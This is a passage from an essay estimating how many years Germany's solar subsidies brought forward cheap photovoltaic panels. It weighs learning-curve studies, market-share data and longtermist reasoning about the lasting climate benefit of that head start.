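Germany's PV manufacturing industry did not last. Smith noted in 2008 that a German company was the world's largest PV producer. In 2017 Andor and colleagues reported that Solarworld, by then Germany's largest producer, had become insolvent after a series of other bankruptcies. The solar advocates were right about the price of panels, while the politicians who expected lasting factory jobs were mostly wrong. This is good evidence that at least the advocates had foresight over one or two decades, but it is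 little evidence of anyone's ability to plan for millennia.

McCluskey's wider objection, in his review on Bayesian Investor, is that the book gives near-term reasons for good deeds and then credits longtermism for them. If cleaner air is reason enough to decarbonise, the example cannot show that longtermist reasoning adds anything. He also cites the book's example of the Qin dynasty, which planned to rule for 10,000 generations and fell after 15 years. He doubts that caring about a more distant future makes people better at helping it.

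MacAskill's book has its own test for the long-run value of an action, which multiplies three factors. Significance is how much better a state of affairs makes the world while it lasts. Persistence is how long it lasts. Contingency is how much it depended on the action. An action that scores close to zero on any of the three therefore has little long-run value.

For solar power, the result depends on which state of affairs one considers. Suppose it is the availability of cheap panels, which remain important for a century. If panels would have become cheap two years later without the German policy, the policy accounts for two of those hundred years, a contingency of 2 percent. If cheap panels remained important for a thousand years, the contingency would fall to 0.2 percent, and multiplying it by the duration would still give two years of cheap panels. By this measure, the policy was useful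 but did little for the distant future.

Even a short head start has a lasting effect on the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, because the gas stays there for so long. With a head start of one year, the world gets each year the solar power it would otherwise have had a year later. Over the whole period of growth, the extra power adds up to one year's output at the final level. Suppose solar power eventually avoids 5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, which it could do by replacing coal power equal to about a sixth of the electricity the world now generates. A head start of one or two years would then prevent 5 to 10 billion tonnes of emissions in total.

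A trillion tonnes of CO₂ is usually estimated to warm the planet by about 0.45 °C, so the avoided emissions would reduce warming by two to five thousandths of a degree. That is tiny, but it is 45 to 90 times what Lomborg calculated, and some of the reduction would last for many thousands of years. Sea level rise and other slow effects of warming would be slightly smaller throughout that time. On MacAskill's test, the effect has low significance but very high persistence.

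The same calculation also lowers the estimated cost per tonne. If Lomborg's 130 billion dollars prevented 5 to 10 billion tonnes of emissions, Germany paid between 13 and 26 dollars a tonne. Even a lead of six months would bring the price down to about 52 dollars. If McCluskey's "year or two" is right, even a lead that short made the tariffs a fairly cheap way to cut emissions.

Three things could shrink this benefit. Someone may later burn the coal and gas that cheap panels kept in the ground. Future generations may also learn to remove carbon dioxide from the air cheaply, which would end the effect long before natural processes do, though MacAskill warns against counting on it. The calculation also depends on the lead of a year or two lasting until solar power stops growing. Germany's 33,000 MW was a large addition to the world's panels in 2012, but factories now make that much capacity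 in a few weeks, so the lead may have narrowed as other countries bought more.

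## How much sooner solar became cheap because of Germany

A rough calculation can test McCluskey's estimate of a "year or two". The result depends on whether making more panels lowers their price, how much of the world's demand came from Germany, and how fast the market would have grown without German demand.

### Whether production makes panels cheaper

The experience curve alone cannot show how much sooner solar became cheap because of Germany. Suppose panels get 10 percent cheaper every year because of discoveries in university laboratories, production has no effect on the price, and cumulative production grows by 39 percent a year. Cumulative production then doubles every 2.1 years, while the price falls by 20 percent. Prices would follow Swanson's law perfectly, yet a subsidy that doubled production would not make panels any cheaper. As *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and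 Implications for the Future* (2010) points out, costs can fit both a steady fall over time and an experience curve when cumulative production grows exponentially. Solar production has grown roughly exponentially.

The falling price may also have caused some of the growth in production. If sales rise by 1.5 percent for every 1 percent fall in price, the price fall in this example accounts for nearly half of the growth. *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change* (Nordhaus 2014) warns that learning curves cause major, underappreciated problems in climate and energy models. A model that attributes the whole price fall to production will overestimate what subsidies can achieve.

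Researchers can add a time trend to their statistics, but time and the logarithm of cumulative production usually rise together in nearly straight lines, which makes the results unstable. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) mentions a 2006 study of renewable energy in which the estimated effect of experience shrank sharply once the researcher added a time trend. The paper therefore studies American arms production in the Second World War, which rose and fell for reasons unrelated to cost because orders depended on battlefield needs. Ford, for example, started making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September, and had cut production steeply by the following spring.

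In three sets of records, Lafond and his co-authors separated the effect of experience from progress that came with time alone. Time alone explained about a third of the fall in labour per unit in 152 series for ships, aircraft and vehicles. It explained 60 percent of the fall in unit costs for more than 500 military products, and 54 percent of the fall in contract prices. Experience explained most of the rest. The journal version of their paper, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), concludes that time and experience mattered "in roughly similar proportions". Ilzetzki's *Learning by necessity* (2024), which covers the same period, finds that plants met surging demand by improving their methods, outsourcing work and reducing absenteeism, mainly where capacity was tightest.

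This is good evidence that extra orders can lower costs, but the even split may not apply to solar panels. The effect of experience varied widely between products, and for contract prices it disappears once the analysis includes a separate time trend for each category of goods. Wartime factories also mostly mass-produced fixed designs, while solar panel designs kept changing.

*Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) gives an equation for the cost of a module, using factors such as its efficiency, the silicon it contains and the size of the factory. It then calculates how much changes in each factor contributed to the fall in cost. In 2015 dollars, the cost per watt fell from $29.07 in 1980 to $4.08 in 2001 and $1.08 in 2012.

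| Cause | Share of the cost fall, 1980–2001 | Share of the cost fall, 2001–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Larger factories | 8% | 36% |
| Larger silicon wafers | 11% | 16% |
| Cheaper materials other than silicon | 22% | 14% |
| More efficient modules | 24% | 12% |
| Less silicon per module | 15% | 8% |
| Fewer rejects | 7% | 7% |
| Cheaper silicon | 18% | 3% |
| Other factory costs | −5% | 4% |

Larger factories became the main cause of solar's falling cost during the German boom. A typical plant could make 13 MW of modules a year in 2001 and 1,000 MW in 2012. A plant of the 2012 size would have needed about two and a half years to make as many solar cells as existed in the whole world at the end of 2002. Companies would not have built plants this large without a much bigger market.

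Kavlak and colleagues attribute about 60 percent of the fall in solar costs between 1980 and 2012 to policies around the world that enlarged the market. This figure combines the contributions of economies of scale, learning on the factory floor and half of all research. They assume that companies did that half of the research because the market was growing. If company research had achieved nothing, the share would still be about a third. They also estimate that at most 23 percent of the fall came from outside the solar industry, so the chipmakers' progress that McCluskey mentions could explain no more than that.

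These percentages depend heavily on the assumptions. In a similar analysis in 2006, Nemet attributed 46 percent of the cost fall between 1980 and 2001 to larger factories, compared with 8 percent in the table, partly because he assumed that a larger factory lowers nearly all costs, including materials. Nemet (2012), in *Solar Photovoltaics*, notes that government and university programmes produced 10 of the 16 breakthroughs in cell efficiency. Almost all of the 20 most important improvements in PV date from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s, long before Germany had a solar market. Green (2019), in *How Did Solar Cells Get So Cheap?*, objects that Kavlak's method overlooks chance encounters between people and events, without which solar power would probably still be expensive.

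*Drivers of cost reduction in solar photovoltaics* (Pillai, 2015) provides evidence against the idea that each company cut costs by learning from practice, but not against the idea that a growing market made panels cheaper. In data on 15 companies from 2005 to 2012, neither cumulative output nor factory size had a significant effect on costs once the analysis included the price of silicon, the growing share of Chinese companies, technical improvements and investment across the industry. Some of these factors themselves depend on demand. Manufacturing equipment was cheaper in years when the industry bought more of it, and silicon became cheaper after suppliers expanded to serve solar companies.

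### How much demand Germany added

In rounded figures, Germany installed at least half of the world's new PV capacity every year from 2004 to 2007. Its share fell to about 30 percent in 2008, when Spain had a short boom, and returned to about half in 2009. It was still over 40 percent in 2010 but only about a quarter in 2011 and 2012. Germany had roughly 40 to 45 percent of the world's total installed PV capacity from 2005 to 2010. By the end of 2012, that share had fallen to a third, or 33,000 MW out of about 100,000 MW.

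At first this demand stopped module prices from falling, and in some years they rose slightly. The Dutch energy research centre ECN had already observed in a 2004 report that a large increase in support raises module prices for a time. Until the mid-2000s, solar companies mostly used silicon that chipmakers had rejected as not pure enough. Around 2006, solar companies needed more silicon than the whole chip industry, and the producers of purified silicon could not yet supply both.

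During a shortage, an extra German order adds little to world panel production. It mostly diverts panels from buyers elsewhere who would have paid slightly less. The German boom therefore lowered prices mainly by prompting companies to build factories.

Those factories were increasingly Chinese. Six oil and electronics companies, including BP, Shell and Sharp, made 72 percent of the world's solar cells in 2001 but only 13 percent in 2010. *Demanding Innovation* (Gerarden 2022) reports that Chinese companies produced about two thirds of the world's panels between 2010 and 2015. World production grew sixteenfold from 2005 to 2012, according to Pillai, and the companies in Pillai's dataset earned gross margins of around 20 percent until 2010. Then supply overtook demand, and the margin fell from 22 percent in 2010 to 2 percent in 2012. That drop would lower the price by a fifth even if costs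 stayed the same, so part of the price collapse came from a fall in manufacturers' profits.

Germany was only one cause of the Chinese expansion. *The Power of Industrial Policy* (Gentile, Hémous and Marullaz, 2025) attributes part of the industry's rise to Chinese industrial policy. Without Germany, government support for factories could have made up for some of the missing demand, although Nemet found that the Chinese government took little interest in solar power in the early years.

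Gerarden's 2023 study in *Management Science* estimates what would have happened without subsidies to buyers. It covers 15 manufacturers from 2010 to 2015, which together held about 70 percent of the market for conventional panels. It divides the world into four markets: Germany, Japan, the United States and everywhere else. Gerarden first estimated how sales in each market respond to prices and subsidies. He then used market shares to infer each company's costs and how much they fall when its panels become more efficient. Each improvement in efficiency cost a company about $109 million, so a company would invest only if it expected to sell enough panels to earn the money back.

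Gerarden estimates that the world would have bought 51 percent fewer panels, measured in watts, if no country had subsidized them and costs had still fallen as fast. German subsidies account for 24 percent of that difference, or about 12 percent of world sales. When Gerarden accounts for companies investing less because they expect fewer buyers, sales without subsidies are 78 percent lower, and prices fall only about a third as much as they did.

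Gerarden's 78 percent figure assumes that without subsidies, savings from sources other than efficiency would have shrunk in the same proportion as savings from efficiency. He calls this assumption "somewhat speculative", and better efficiency explains only 3 to 32 percent of the fall in costs over the period. The assumption more than doubles the estimated economic benefit of the subsidies compared with a calculation that ignores innovation. If only efficiency responds to the subsidies, the estimated benefit rises by just 4 percent.

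Gerarden also ran the model with every country's subsidies except Germany's. In that run, companies improve their panels more slowly, and 86 percent of the sales lost because of the slower improvement are outside Germany. This supports the claim that most of the benefit went abroad, but the same would be true of any fall in the world price, because Germany bought only about 13 percent of the panels these companies sold between 2010 and 2015. The paper gives no total for the lost sales, so the benefit abroad could still have been small.

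Gerarden's model starts after the early boom, so it takes the silicon plants and Chinese factories of those years as given. It also measures innovation only through panel efficiency, which leaves out the larger factories that Kavlak and colleagues found most important. Germany may therefore have contributed more between 2004 and 2009 than Gerarden's results suggest.

### How many years Germany gained

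None of these studies converts the German contribution into years. The following calculation is only an illustration, but it shows which assumptions matter. It removes the German third of the world's capacity at the end of 2012 and leaves the rest unchanged. With a learning rate of 20 percent (b = 0.322), the price changes by a factor of

(2/3)^(−0.322) = 1.14

Panels would therefore have cost 14 percent more. The other countries would have had to increase their total capacity by half to bring the price down to its actual level. That would have taken 1.2 years if capacity grew by 40 percent a year and 1.8 years if it grew by 25 percent. Growth since 2012 has been between these rates.

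Removing only the German panels leaves out Germany's influence on the countries that copied its tariff. If half of the remaining demand also depended on Germany's example, only a third of the world's capacity would be left. Prices would be 42 percent higher, and the delay would be 3.3 to 4.9 years. Half is a generous assumption, because Japan and California had supported solar power before the EEG.

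The delay is shorter if part of the price fall would have happened over time regardless of how many panels were built. If that part was half, as in the wartime data, the missing panels would raise the price by only half as much in logarithmic terms, and the delay would also halve.

| Assumption | Price at the end of 2012 | Delay at 40% growth a year | Delay at 25% growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
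| Only the German panels are missing | 14% higher | 1.2 years | 1.8 years |
| Half of the other demand is missing too | 42% higher | 3.3 years | 4.9 years |
| Only the German panels are missing; half the price fall came from time | 7% higher | 0.6 years | 0.9 years |
| Half of the other demand is missing too; half the price fall came from time | 19% higher | 1.6 years | 2.5 years |
| The whole price fall came from time | unchanged | none | none |

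McCluskey's "year or two" fits these results quite well. A much longer delay is hard to justify. At 25 percent annual growth, a ten-year delay would require Germany to have been responsible for about 90 percent of the world's panels, even if production caused the entire fall in price.

The estimate of Germany's share is not a major source of error. Strictly speaking, the experience curve depends on panels made rather than panels installed. Pillai's figures imply that the world had made about 110,000 MW of panels by the end of 2012. With that total, Germany's share is 30 percent, and the delay in the first row becomes 1.1 to 1.6 years.

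The reaction of other buyers is much less certain. Under most of Gerarden's estimates of price sensitivity, a 14 percent higher price would reduce sales outside Germany by roughly 15 to 30 percent, which would lengthen the delay. But the silicon shortage would have been milder without German demand, and other countries could have bought some of the panels that went to German roofs.

The calculation also assumes that the market would have kept growing at the same rate, but solar power had already gone through one long lull after the American cuts of the 1980s. If investors had lost interest again around 2004, and no other government had stepped in for five years, the delay could have been about five years, regardless of Germany's share of the panels. Nemet thinks other buyers might have taken over Germany's role, which would make such a long pause less likely.

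A delay in 2012 also might not have lasted. If other countries had still bought as many panels as they actually did, the missing 33,000 MW would have been about 3 percent of the total by the time the world reached 1,000,000 MW. At 25 percent growth, the delay would then have been about two months. Germany could have had a lasting effect on the timing only if cheaper panels and the German example led other countries to buy more than they otherwise would have. The earlier estimate of 5 to 10 billion tonnes of avoided emissions assumes that they did.
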